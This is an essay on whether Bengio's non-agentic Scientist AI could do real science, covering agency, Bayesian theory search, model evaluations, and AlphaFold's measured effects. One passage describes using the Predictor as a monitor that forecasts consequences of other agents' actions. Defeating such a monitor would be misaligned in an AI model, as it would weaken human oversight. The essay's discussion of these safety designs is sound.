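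Forum users had much the same dispute in the comments on Bengio and colleagues' summary of their 2025 paper. One commenter wrote that anyone who plans to run the experiments Scientist AI suggests is dealing with an agent. Another replied that an agent's outputs are worrying because training selects them to bring about certain outcomes, while an oracle's answer does not depend on what people will do with it. The reply seems right under the definition Bengio's group uses, because the goals that the laboratory as a whole pursues belong to the researchers.

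Even a non-agentic AI that answers honestly might recommend using an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out that the most capable resource available to the user of a tool AI is often the AI itself, so the best plan may be to have it act as an agent. If someone asked Scientist AI for the fastest way to test a lung drug, it might answer that an autonomous laboratory would probably finish first. That answer would be awkward for LawZero, but it would be a prediction about speed, and a slower method without an agent could still work.

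### Deciding what to think about next

A more fundamental objection is about where new ideas come from. The three theories of the lung drug use familiar concepts such as inflammation and airways. The true explanation may need a concept nobody has yet, perhaps because what doctors call one disease is really two. To find it, a researcher has to notice that something doesn't fit, keep coming back to it, and drop unproductive lines of thought. On this view, thinking is itself a series of actions, and a thinker needs a goal to choose among them.

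Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from models of the brain, has defended a view of this kind. He suggests that reward in the brain can depend directly on what a person imagines or thinks about, whereas in machine learning it typically depends on states and actions. A brain that works this way could learn which thoughts are worth pursuing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, likewise says a mind must have a goal, though he is talking about minds in general, not science.

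This is the most direct argument that research requires agency, because having people run the experiments that Scientist AI suggests does not fully answer it. If people also have to supply the new concepts, the system does much less than its designers promise.

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues deny the premise, saying that a system can generate hypotheses without human-like agency. The design suggests a fuller reply. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, training pushes the Explainer to find statements that account well for the data the system has already seen. This gives the system a standard for preferring some thoughts to others without any preference about how the world should be. Bengio's group could therefore agree that discovery needs a directed choice of thoughts and still deny that it needs goals in the world.

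If critics accept that distinction, much of the disagreement is about the word "agency". The remaining question is whether this kind of training can support a long search. A new concept may explain the data worse than the old ones until someone has worked on it for months, and a system that favors whatever fits best now could give up on it too early. Assigning probability to several theories, as a posterior does, would help with theories the system has already proposed, but not with concepts nobody has formulated. The argument from the brain doesn't settle this question either, because it describes how people seem to find new ideas, and a machine might do it differently.

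### Repairs and dead ends

Running an experiment is a single step in the 2025 account of the research cycle, but it involves much of the work in a real laboratory. In the scan study from the lung example, the scanner's software might reject some of the files, two patients might miss their appointments and a batch of blood samples might thaw. The first analysis might give an impossible result because someone recorded a dose in the wrong unit. These problems require someone to notice each one, try a repair and check whether it worked, rather than a new theory of the lung.

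A system that only answers questions could help with every repair, but a researcher would have to ask for the help and carry out the advice. If a study involves 300 small decisions and each takes a researcher five minutes to describe, read about and carry out, the total is 25 hours. That hardly matters in a trial that follows patients for a year, but it is more than three working days for a data analysis that an agent could finish overnight. The objection is therefore much stronger for computational research than for slow clinical work. Gwern makes the general point with Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

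Wiblin raised a related worry in the 80,000 Hours interview. A year or two earlier, he said, AI models already had enormous knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page, and they needed a lot of extra training to be useful in practice. Scientist AI might likewise know a great deal of biology and still give poor advice about a jammed instrument.

Bengio answered that developers could train the system on records of what any agents, including people, did, what they observed and what followed. The system would learn from these records how likely an action is to achieve a given goal. This reasonably answers the worry about practical knowledge, if good records exist. But the delay remains unless the system becomes an agent, because a person still has to carry out its advice.

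Another option is to let ordinary agents do the practical work while Scientist AI monitors them. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that discusses Scientist AI as part of a wider system of safeguards, takes this approach. In its example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. A laboratory could use the same arrangement for its instruments and keep most of the agent's speed. But the research would then depend on agents, and Scientist AI would contribute more to safety than to discovery.

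Gwern doubts that people will remain useful in such a process for long. In "advanced chess", where people play with a chess program's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If an adviser becomes much better than the researcher at choosing experiments, overruling it will usually lead to a worse choice.

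This is a fair warning about routine choices. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner, and there is no comparable score for deciding whether a lung drug is worth its side effects or which of two diseases deserves the money. Researchers could let a system choose the next scan and still make those decisions themselves, without adding 300 five-minute waits to a study.

### Learning from one's own attempts

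Experienced researchers can often tell early that a project will fail, or that an odd result deserves another week of work. They seem to learn this largely from their own attempts, and journals publish few of the failures. Critics argue that an AI system would have to learn research judgment the same way, by trying things and seeing what happens.

Gwern gives two reasons why learning from records of other people's work may not be enough. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records do not contain them, and a system that learns only from experts may go badly wrong as soon as it meets an unfamiliar situation. Some successes are also too rare to turn up by chance. Random robot arm movements would probably not include a single successful grip, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements. A learner has to try its best guess, see how it fails and try a better one.

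His best-known example is AlphaGo, which Bengio's group also cites, but for its use of generated games. The two readings are compatible. AlphaGo learned from the results of its own moves, and it could do so millions of times without acting in the outside world because it had the exact rules of Go. A system that practiced on simulated lungs would learn good judgment about the simulation, and would learn the simulation's mistakes along with it.

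Bengio's published reply is again that the system can learn from anyone's attempts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he acknowledged that, for now, the system would need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new results that don't fit into its input. He hopes to borrow solutions from research on continual learning, which aims to let models absorb new information as they go. A researcher who sees an experiment fail on Monday judges differently on Tuesday. Under the July 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI could take the failure into account by then if someone typed it in, but its underlying judgment would change only at the next retraining.

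Another possible reply is that judgment can itself be treated as a prediction problem. The Predictor could estimate the probability that a line of work will produce a clear result within a year. It could learn to do this from records of enough successful and failed projects, without having the result as a goal. Whether this works would depend on the quality of the records. Training on published papers would make its estimates too optimistic. Complete laboratory logs that include failed runs would be much better, and automated laboratories could presumably record these cheaply.

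The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is one of the few criticisms aimed directly at the system's value for science. It argues that actively seeking out information is in practice the best way to do science, so Bengio's team would always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. It also makes a stronger claim based on the theory of causal inference, which holds that without causal assumptions or actions, no amount of data can show how two things that rise and fall together, such as the protein and the scarring, are causally related. The post concludes that a system which learns only conditional probabilities cannot find the right causal model.

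A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they say that one thing causes another. The author answered that a system relying on such statements would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist.

Both overlook that the system that learns from an experiment doesn't have to be the one that runs it. In a randomized trial of the lung drug, chance decides who gets the drug, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. A system that reads the results and knows how the trial worked can draw that conclusion as well as the doctors who ran it. Scientist AI could also ask for a new trial if existing trials leave the question open. The theory of causal inference therefore shows that science requires experiments, but it doesn't show that the AI has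 to run them.

The post's practical claim still holds despite this reply. A system that can try something immediately will collect more of the evidence it needs than one that has to ask people first. The size of that advantage depends on how quickly people respond and how long each experiment takes.

### What agency saves and costs

Computing power gets the least attention in this debate. Another commenter under the summary by Bengio and colleagues asked whether a given amount of it would produce the same ability to "cure cancer" if developers didn't train the system towards outcomes. The commenter thought that because agency is useful, it probably increases ability per unit of computing power. A less agentic system would then need more computing power to reach the same level, and the extra power might bring some agency back. The commenter was unsure whether anyone could work out which effect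 is larger without running experiments.

Gwern says in general terms that agents can get better results with less computation and data. But he concedes that they are harder to build, that training them can take much more computing power, and that they may need more or less data depending on the case. He is mainly confident about how well they perform once trained, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. His essay is therefore weak evidence that an agent for science would take less effort, computing power or data to develop.

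Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and much the same data. He told 80,000 Hours that it might even be more capable, since its training encourages structured reasoning and causal explanations that hold up in new situations. Wiblin was skeptical because he thought AI companies would be investing in the approach if that were true. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. His group published the mathematics that summer, so this explanation will become less convincing if the companies still stay away. But their choices are weak evidence about the approach's value for science in particular, since they also sell agents for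 office work and programming.

A more obvious benefit of a system that acts is that it saves labor. Yudkowsky noted in his 2012 reply that most software acts without human input, because getting that input usually takes too much effort or adds too little. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mix without involving the driver. The same reasoning applies to routine laboratory work, where an AI that only advises saves none of the hours people spend carrying out its suggestions.

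Wiblin writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio now responds by proposing an agent built from the Predictor. It would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then act on those estimates. Such an agent could make the 300 small decisions in a study by itself, but it would no longer be the non-agentic research tool described in the 2025 paper.

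## Whether a model that weighs theories can be built for real science

Bengio's research tool and the agent he now proposes to build from the Predictor would both need a system that can weigh theories about a real subject. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to write out. Nobody had yet shown how to scale these methods up.

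The theories in these early tests were causal models. The simplest kind is a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow might run from a blood protein to lung scarring, for example. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 by Deleu and others, who used GFlowNets to generate each causal model with approximately its posterior probability. A GFlowNet can draw a diagram one arrow at a time. Its reward is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, a product that a computer can calculate for one diagram without evaluating the others.

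Examining every possible diagram quickly becomes impossible as quantities are added. If arrows may not form a loop, there are 25 possible diagrams for three quantities, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. Researchers can calculate the exact posterior for five quantities and check a network against it, but for ten, a computer that scored a million diagrams a second would need more than 100,000 years. A theory of lung disease would involve far more than ten quantities, and would also have to specify how strong each effect is and in which patients it occurs. Success on small diagrams therefore shows that the training method can work, but is weak evidence that it would work for lung disease.

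### Theories that nobody proposes

Most generative AI learns from examples of what it should produce. A network that generates theories can't learn this way, because nobody has a collection of theories sampled according to their true probabilities. It has to propose a theory and then find out how well it scores. Bengio and colleagues compare the network to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each place is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The searcher can use known mountains to guess where others might be, but would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding them all.

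A theory that the network never generates gets no weight in its predictions, however well the theory fits the data. In the lung drug example, the three theories had probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Suppose that what doctors call one disease is really two, that the drug works against only one of them, and that this fourth theory would have a probability of 60 percent if anyone considered it. The other three would then fall to 20, 12 and 8 percent. A system that had missed the fourth theory would still report 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a researcher couldn't tell from those numbers that a theory was missing. The training loss might not show this either, because the network computes the loss only for theories it has tried.

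As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human theories as hypotheses, which it would score by length and fit to the data. They claim only that the system would then not overlook theories scientists have already proposed. That could be valuable in medicine, where no one can read all the research. However, many published theories are too vague to score. A phrase such as "may modulate inflammation" doesn't give the probability of a positive scan, so someone would have to turn it into a model that does.

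The network may also find roughly the right theory but get its details wrong, so that the parts don't quite fit together. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be easier to handle, because existing methods can estimate a network's errors and put a confidence interval around each probability. But in the July 2026 paper, they leave it to future work to measure the uncertainty that comes from too little computation rather than too little data.

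The system can underrate a good theory even after the network has found it. To score a theory, the system has to calculate how probable the data would be if the theory were true, which is often too hard to do exactly. The 2025 paper suggests using the Predictor for this calculation as well. If a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the Predictor will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data, and the theory will get too little weight. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage because it favors theories that people can use. But it could also rank a true theory below a worse one that is easier to apply.

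### Language models as a source of theories

People often write about causes and reasons, so language models have learned from many explanations. The 2025 paper suggests that this may make them well suited to generating hypotheses. A language model could start from informed guesses, whereas a network trained from scratch would have to search almost blindly. The later design also makes it safer in principle to use a language model this way, because the part that proposes ideas no longer has to be neutral.

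*BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method that puts a language model inside a Bayesian loop. The program keeps a set of hypotheses, removes those that conflict with the answers so far, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Its developers report substantial improvements over earlier methods on tasks that involve several rounds of questions.

*BED-LLM* also avoids a shortcut that would cause trouble in a laboratory, which is to assume that each hypothesis determines the answer to every question. Under that assumption, a question is worth asking whenever its answer is hard to predict, so a coin toss would rate as an excellent experiment. *BED-LLM* allows for answers that remain uncertain even if a hypothesis is true. Removing hypotheses that conflict with past answers is riskier when results are noisy. In the lung example, the inflammation theory gives the scan a 10 percent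 chance of being negative, so even if the theory were true, a strict filter would discard it after one scan in ten. A laboratory version would have to lower the theory's weight instead.

The largest test of theories proposed by a language model comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system that searches for up to 100 papers on a question, extracts their findings and uses a language model to turn them into general laws. Each law comes with the conditions under which it should hold and the evidence for it. The researchers used Theorizer to generate 2,856 theories from 100 questions about AI and language processing. Most of the theories contained one or two laws.

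Running thousands of new experiments was impractical, so the researchers tested the laws against later papers. The system could use research published up to June 2025. For each law, a language model wrote specific predictions and described the kind of comparison that would count as a fair test. A search tool then looked for relevant papers from July to December 2025, and a language model judged whether each paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or did neither. This produced 16,713 comparisons with 4,554 papers.

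The researchers asked for accurate laws in one condition and novel laws in another. In each condition, they compared laws based on the retrieved papers with laws that the language model wrote from memory. They also asked the model how likely its own laws were to be true:

| Goal and source | Laws tested by at least one later paper | Average support among tested predictions | Model's own estimate that its laws were true |
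|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate laws, from memory | 45% | 88% | 79% |
| Accurate laws, from papers | 51% | 90% | 83% |
| Novel laws, from memory | 4% | 34% | 67% |
| Novel laws, from papers | 16% | 61% | 76% |

Reading the papers helped only a little with accurate laws, perhaps because many of these laws were close to what the field already believed. The novel laws are a better test of whether a system can propose something useful that researchers don't already know. Reading the papers nearly doubled the support for them, but only to 61 percent, well below 90 percent. Later papers also tested few of the novel laws, including only 34 of those written from memory.

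The model's estimates were also least reliable for novel laws. It was slightly too cautious about the accurate laws, but it gave novel laws written from memory an average probability of 67 percent, when the evidence supported only about half that share of predictions. The comparison is rough, because the model rated all of its laws and the later papers tested only some. The pattern is still worrying for a research tool, because scientists would most need good probabilities for untested ideas.

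Ai2 warns in *Theorizer*, its announcement of the system, that published research favors positive results, which makes contradictory evidence harder to find. The support figures are therefore probably too high. Ai2 also says the system works best in fields such as AI, where many papers are free to read. A medical version would have to do without many paywalled studies. But the laws came from GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed, so a current model might do better.

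Theorizer also gives some evidence on the exploration problem. When the researchers repeatedly asked for theories on the same question, the model working from memory soon began to repeat itself. Laws based on papers repeated less, probably because each search found different papers. A language model may thus start with several good theories and then keep returning to them unless new information directs it elsewhere. Theorizer generates laws and cites evidence for them, but it doesn't calculate a posterior over rival explanations, as the world model would have to.

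### When every theory on the list is wrong

If the true theory is missing, more data can make a Bayesian system more confident in a false one. Suppose that the system considers only two theories of the lung drug. If the drug blocks inflammation, 80 percent of treated patients should improve. If it does nothing, 30 percent should. In fact the drug works against only one of two diseases that doctors have confused, and 60 percent improve. The system starts with even odds and sees 100 patients, of whom 60 improve. The odds in favor of the inflammation theory are then

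(0.8 / 0.3)^60 × (0.2 / 0.7)^40 ≈ 6,200 to 1

The system gives the inflammation theory a probability above 99.9 percent and predicts that 80 percent of future patients will improve. After another 100 patients with the same result, the odds in its favor are about 39 million to one. If only 50 of the first 100 patients had improved, the system would have given odds of about 800,000 to one that the drug does nothing.

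The formula compares the theories only with each other, so it can't show that both are bad. A separate check of how well the leading theory fits would expose the problem. If the true improvement rate were 80 percent, 60 or fewer patients would improve in less than one in 200,000 trials of 100 patients. Once someone adds the true theory, the Bayesian calculation works well again. The true theory should overtake the inflammation theory after about 130 patients, even if it takes 20 more bits to write down.

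Bengio and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming, in their mathematical framework, that at least one of the possible theories is correct. They defend the assumption by allowing theories of any length in words, mathematics or computer code, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. This reasonably answers the worry that the true theory can't be written down. But if the system never proposes a theory it could express, that theory is still missing in practice, so the exploration problem remains.

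In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested how well language models perform when the theory they have to work with is wrong. They gave each model a standard laboratory task, measuring how a material conducts, stores and loses heat. The model received the results of one heating experiment and a program that simulated heat flow. It could design up to four more experiments, and then had to report three properties, each with a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time.

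In some tasks, the simulator lacked part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The "real" samples were more detailed simulations, so the researchers knew the correct answers. In one example, the simulator's best fit looked almost perfect, but it put the conductivity 12 percent too low. The only clue to the mistake was a pattern in the small remaining differences between the fit and the data.

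When some of the physics was missing, most models reported wrong values with narrow ranges. The ranges from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 contained the true value 62 percent of the time, and those from three models with openly available weights only 20 to 38 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (94 percent) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (99 percent) did much better at their default settings. Most models could pick the right simulator from a list but failed to notice when every option was wrong, though only three tasks tested this.

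A model could have done well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the researchers also used a score that penalizes width. The score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better. If the true value is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. When physics was missing, Fable scored 0.020 and Astra 0.037, so both were accurate as well as cautious. Opus scored 0.77.

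They succeeded partly by choosing experiments in which the simulator's flaw hardly mattered. Gentle heating, for example, reduces the effect of some of the missing physics. Even when Astra didn't name the missing effect, its ranges contained the truth 82 percent of the time. A system that chose experiments only by expected information gain would probably have chosen stronger heating, because a larger temperature change is easier to measure. The formula assumes that one of the listed theories is right, so an experiment doesn't score higher for staying reliable if they are all wrong. Scientist AI would need another way to identify such experiments.

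Weston and colleagues also found that good predictions can come from a wrong theory. They asked the models to predict the result of an experiment they couldn't run, with three times the permitted heating power and duration. Astra and the current Claude models gave a range that contained the result in every task with missing physics, even when the properties they reported were wrong. If LawZero tests its Predictor mainly on forecasts, the Predictor could score extremely well while its theories mislead the scientists who read them.

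More computation helped some models. At higher reasoning settings, Opus improved its score more than tenfold, although the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning to make such a correction. Older models and open-weight models gained nothing. Asking models for wider ranges didn't help either. These results don't refute the claim that a Predictor would approach the posterior with more computation, because nobody trained these models to approach it. But if the posterior leaves out the true theory, getting closer to it won't correct the error.

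The results fit somewhat awkwardly with LawZero's claim that overconfidence is a weakness of ordinary training, because two commercial models working as agents largely avoided it on this problem. The problem is narrow, and the same models could be badly overconfident about lungs. Even so, a Predictor would have to do better than these models to show that its special training makes it more accurate.

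### The language of the theories

The prior gives shorter theories higher probability, so the language they are written in can determine which one starts ahead. One language might have a short term for inflammation but need a long description of how airways widen, while another might do the opposite. The inflammation theory could then be ten bits shorter than the airway theory in the first language and ten bits longer in the second. Before anyone had collected data, the odds in favor of the inflammation theory would be about 1,000 to one in the first language and one to 1,000 in the second.

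Enough evidence can correct this. The lung scan from the earlier example would favor the right theory over the other by about 2.5 bits on average, so four such studies would roughly cancel a ten-bit handicap. The handicap is also limited, because if two languages can both express any computer program, a theory can't be longer in one than in the other by more than the length of a program that translates between them. This limit doesn't grow with more data, so the choice of language eventually stops mattering.

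But a translator could easily be thousands of bits long. At 2.5 bits per study, it would take about 400 studies to overcome a difference of 1,000 bits, and few medical questions get that many. The choice of language therefore matters most where data are scarce, which is also where a Bayesian system should be most useful. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the Bayesian method is neutral enough about which theories to consider. A laboratory could at least repeat the calculation in several languages and distrust any ranking that changed.

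In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues raise the related problem that many different programs can express the same causal theory. The system has to learn to recognize when programs are equivalent, which can be difficult, or it might treat one strong theory as several weak ones. Some differences between theories are also impossible to test. For example, a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds makes the same predictions as one in which its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms. If the system gave each model a 50 percent probability, this would look like an open question that an experiment could settle.

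### Separating facts from claims

The weight of each theory also depends on the data, which in Scientist AI must first go through contextualization. Contextualization counts only measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts, a rule that is harder to apply than it sounds. The July 2026 paper's example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's example of a factual statement is "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many measurements. If a developer enters such conclusions as facts, the system cannot revise them, but if the developer enters them as claims, the system has to establish them again from the studies.

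Measurements raise the same difficulty. A nurse might measure a patient's breathing, type the number into a record and pass it to a researcher, who publishes a group average. It is unclear whether that average is a measurement or a claim by the researcher. If the system treats it as a measurement, it would accept any typing errors or fraud behind it as fact. Treating it as a claim is safer, but most medical evidence would then consist of claims, and the system would have few facts to check them against.

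Bengio and colleagues recognize that most data outside mathematics and formal science consists of things people have said. Their solution is for the Explainer to treat the truth of each claim as one possible reason why someone made it. They expect this to work because one fact can explain many separate records. If the lung drug works, that would help explain why the manufacturer praises it, why doctors recommend it and why patients breathe better.

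But a successful marketing campaign could also explain the praise and the recommendations. Telling the two explanations apart would require measurements of patients, and for many claims nobody has made them. Bengio and colleagues accept that their expectation needs testing. They suggest asking the system about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, to see whether it distinguishes the two. Another test would use fields where the training data contain few direct observations.

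They also mention a more ambitious experiment, in which researchers could take an existing language model, train it further on contextualized data with the new objective, and measure whether its reasoning becomes more accurate. The full Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, but this experiment would probably be much cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch, and it would allow a direct comparison with the same model before the extra training. In late November, LawZero's publication list included no results from these tests, but it also left out the July paper, so it isn't a complete record of the group's work.

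### How far each part has come

The tests so far cover separate parts of the design, and most of them involve systems that LawZero didn't build:

| Part of the design | Closest published test | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling causal theories from a posterior | GFlowNets on short theories about particular domains | Small |
| Choosing questions by information gain, with hypotheses from a language model | *BED-LLM*, on question-and-answer tasks | Small |
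| Proposing theories from published research | Theorizer, with 2,856 theories about AI | Useful in one field, without weighing rival theories |
| Giving reliable ranges when the available theory is wrong | Two commercial language models on simulated heat experiments | Useful on one kind of problem |
| Weighing open-ended theories about a subject such as the lung | None found | Not shown |
| Contextualizing a large body of research | None found | Not shown |
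| Training a Predictor on contextualized data | None found | Not shown |

Researchers have made the most progress on proposing theories and the least on the Predictor, which judges them. A limited system looks feasible with existing methods. A team could choose a few dozen quantities, collect theories from papers and a language model, calculate approximate weights, and check separately whether even the best theory fits the data. Even this would help answer a well-defined question about a drug. A general system that could find and weigh theories across biology would need a much better search and a working form of contextualization.

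## What non-agentic tools have already done for science

For years, scientists have used narrower AI tools that predict or suggest but never act, and economists have measured some of the effects. Bengio's group cites these tools, especially AlphaFold, as evidence that AI can help science without agency, and the tools do show that. It is harder to say how much they have sped up science, because the largest measured effects are on single steps of research and mostly shrink at later stages.

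### AlphaFold and the experiments it was expected to replace

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the chain's sequence from DNA is cheap. To find its shape, researchers usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. This can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Five decades of this work have produced about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1 percent of the proteins whose sequences are known.

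AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the chain with related chains in other organisms, because patterns in how they vary indicate which amino acids are likely to lie close together. It gives a position for each amino acid, with a confidence score. Every two years, teams compete to predict structures that nobody has published yet, and the organizers score each team on roughly the share of amino acids it placed close enough to their measured positions. They treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely scored above 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind released free predictions for 365,000 proteins in July 2021 and for more than 200 million a year later.

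The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that AlphaFold has replaced hardly any experiments so far, despite its accuracy. They counted 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited in the main public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and saw no decline after AlphaFold's release. Over 60 percent of the structures near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

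One reason is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a researcher may need to know its shape when a particular drug binds to it. AlphaFold's confidence scores are also imperfect. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. They add that specialists may prefer to keep doing the work they are trained to do.

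AlphaFold has changed how researchers work out protein structures from X-ray experiments. The easiest way to turn an X-ray pattern into a structure is to start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers could do this for just under half of the proteins that resembled nothing in the archive of known structures. The share rose by 21 percentage points once they could start from a prediction instead. This is close to the division of labor that Bengio's group wants.

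### What happened to research on proteins

To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, the economists Hill and Stein followed 546,646 important proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold's prediction added little, and these proteins served as the comparison group. For the rest, the prediction was mostly new information. Hill and Stein compared how quickly the number of papers about each group grew, leaving out papers that reported structures.

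The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, research on the proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the comparison group, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The estimate falls to 7 to 17 percent if proteins fairly similar to one with a known structure also count as solved. Papers on the newly predicted proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers on the others, which is evidence that AlphaFold caused the change.

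These figures are relative, so they don't measure how much research grew in total. The proteins with earlier structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so they accounted for roughly half of all the papers. A relative rise of 22 percent could therefore mean about 11 percent more protein research overall. It could also mean no increase, if scientists only shifted some of their attention to the newly predicted proteins, raising those proteins' share of the papers from 50 to 55 percent.

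Changing the direction of research can still be valuable. The biochemist Andrea Pauli was trying to find out how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognizes sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of a sperm protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. Her team then suspected that this protein worked together with two others, and their experiments supported the idea. AlphaFold contributed a missing fact, but people came up with the question and the hypothesis and ran the tests.

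A second study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold with similar researchers in the rest of structural biology. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the project's web page, Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science AlphaFold 2*, says the research team kept full control of the methods.

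An increase of nearly half among users is hard to reconcile with a total that barely changed. One likely explanation is that productive scientists adopted the tool sooner, as another study cited by Hill and Stein found. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in resources or strategy. They also inferred use from citations, which probably overstates how much people relied on AlphaFold. The 45 to 49 percent figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the tool helped its users.

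### Faster structures and faster medicines

HIV drugs show how much work remains once a protein's structure is known. Scientists first had to establish that the virus needs a certain enzyme to reproduce. They published the enzyme's structure in 1989 and used it to design molecules that would block it. They then tested the molecules in animals and in people. Regulators hurried the process because of the epidemic and approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in 1995. Developing a drug normally takes 10 to 15 years.

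AlphaFold can help with the early part of this sequence, so Hill and Stein looked for an effect there. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. They found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins by 2024. The estimate is uncertain, and many companies never publish such tests, so they could have missed a real increase.

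The explanation seems more likely to be that biologists still know too little about what the newly predicted proteins do in the body than that promising proteins are scarce. According to an American government program cited by Hill and Stein, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of these. If limited knowledge is the reason, the extra basic research may lead to drugs later.

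The evidence from clinical research is similarly mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other papers in the field to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers who used AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations across their work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists have the resources to test.

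### Choosing experiments in self-driving laboratories

The proponents also expect Scientist AI to reduce the number of experiments. The best evidence for this claim comes from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. The software usually uses Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best recipe in few attempts. After each result, it updates a statistical model that predicts how well each untested recipe would perform and how uncertain that prediction is. It then selects the recipe with the best balance of high predicted performance and high uncertainty.

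Suppose that a laboratory wants to turn the lung drug into an inhaled powder and has a recipe that delivers 70 percent of the dose to the deep lung. The model predicts 72 percent for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 68 percent for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. A common rule is to choose the recipe with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, b. For a predicted value μ with standard deviation σ, this is

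Expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The formula gives about 2.0 points for A and 3.1 for B. The software tries B because B has a fair chance of being much better than the current recipe, even though it will probably be worse.

Scientist AI would choose experiments in a similar way, but it would use expected information gain, which favors experiments that distinguish between theories. Expected improvement favors experiments that are likely to give good results, so a laboratory could use it to find an excellent powder without learning why it works.

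Researchers measure the benefit with the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the guided method needs. If one recipe in a hundred is good enough, a laboratory that picks at random needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. A guided method with an acceleration factor of six would need about 12. The factor doesn't depend on how fast the robots work, so in principle the saving would be the same if people ran the experiments.

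Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 33 such factors from published studies, most of them in materials science and chemistry. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The review concludes that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling. But the 33 values mix several baselines, and the median depends on which comparisons are included:

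| Comparisons included | Number | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 6 |
| Guided search against random search | 19 | 5 |
| New physical experiments, any baseline | 7 | 18 |
| Guided search against people | 1 | 1.3 |

The high median for physical experiments is encouraging, but it comes from only seven values. Three are from studies of one kind of structure by the same lead researcher, and only two used random search as the baseline. Most of the other 26 comparisons replayed stored results or used simulations. Teams are also probably more likely to publish a comparison when their method does better.

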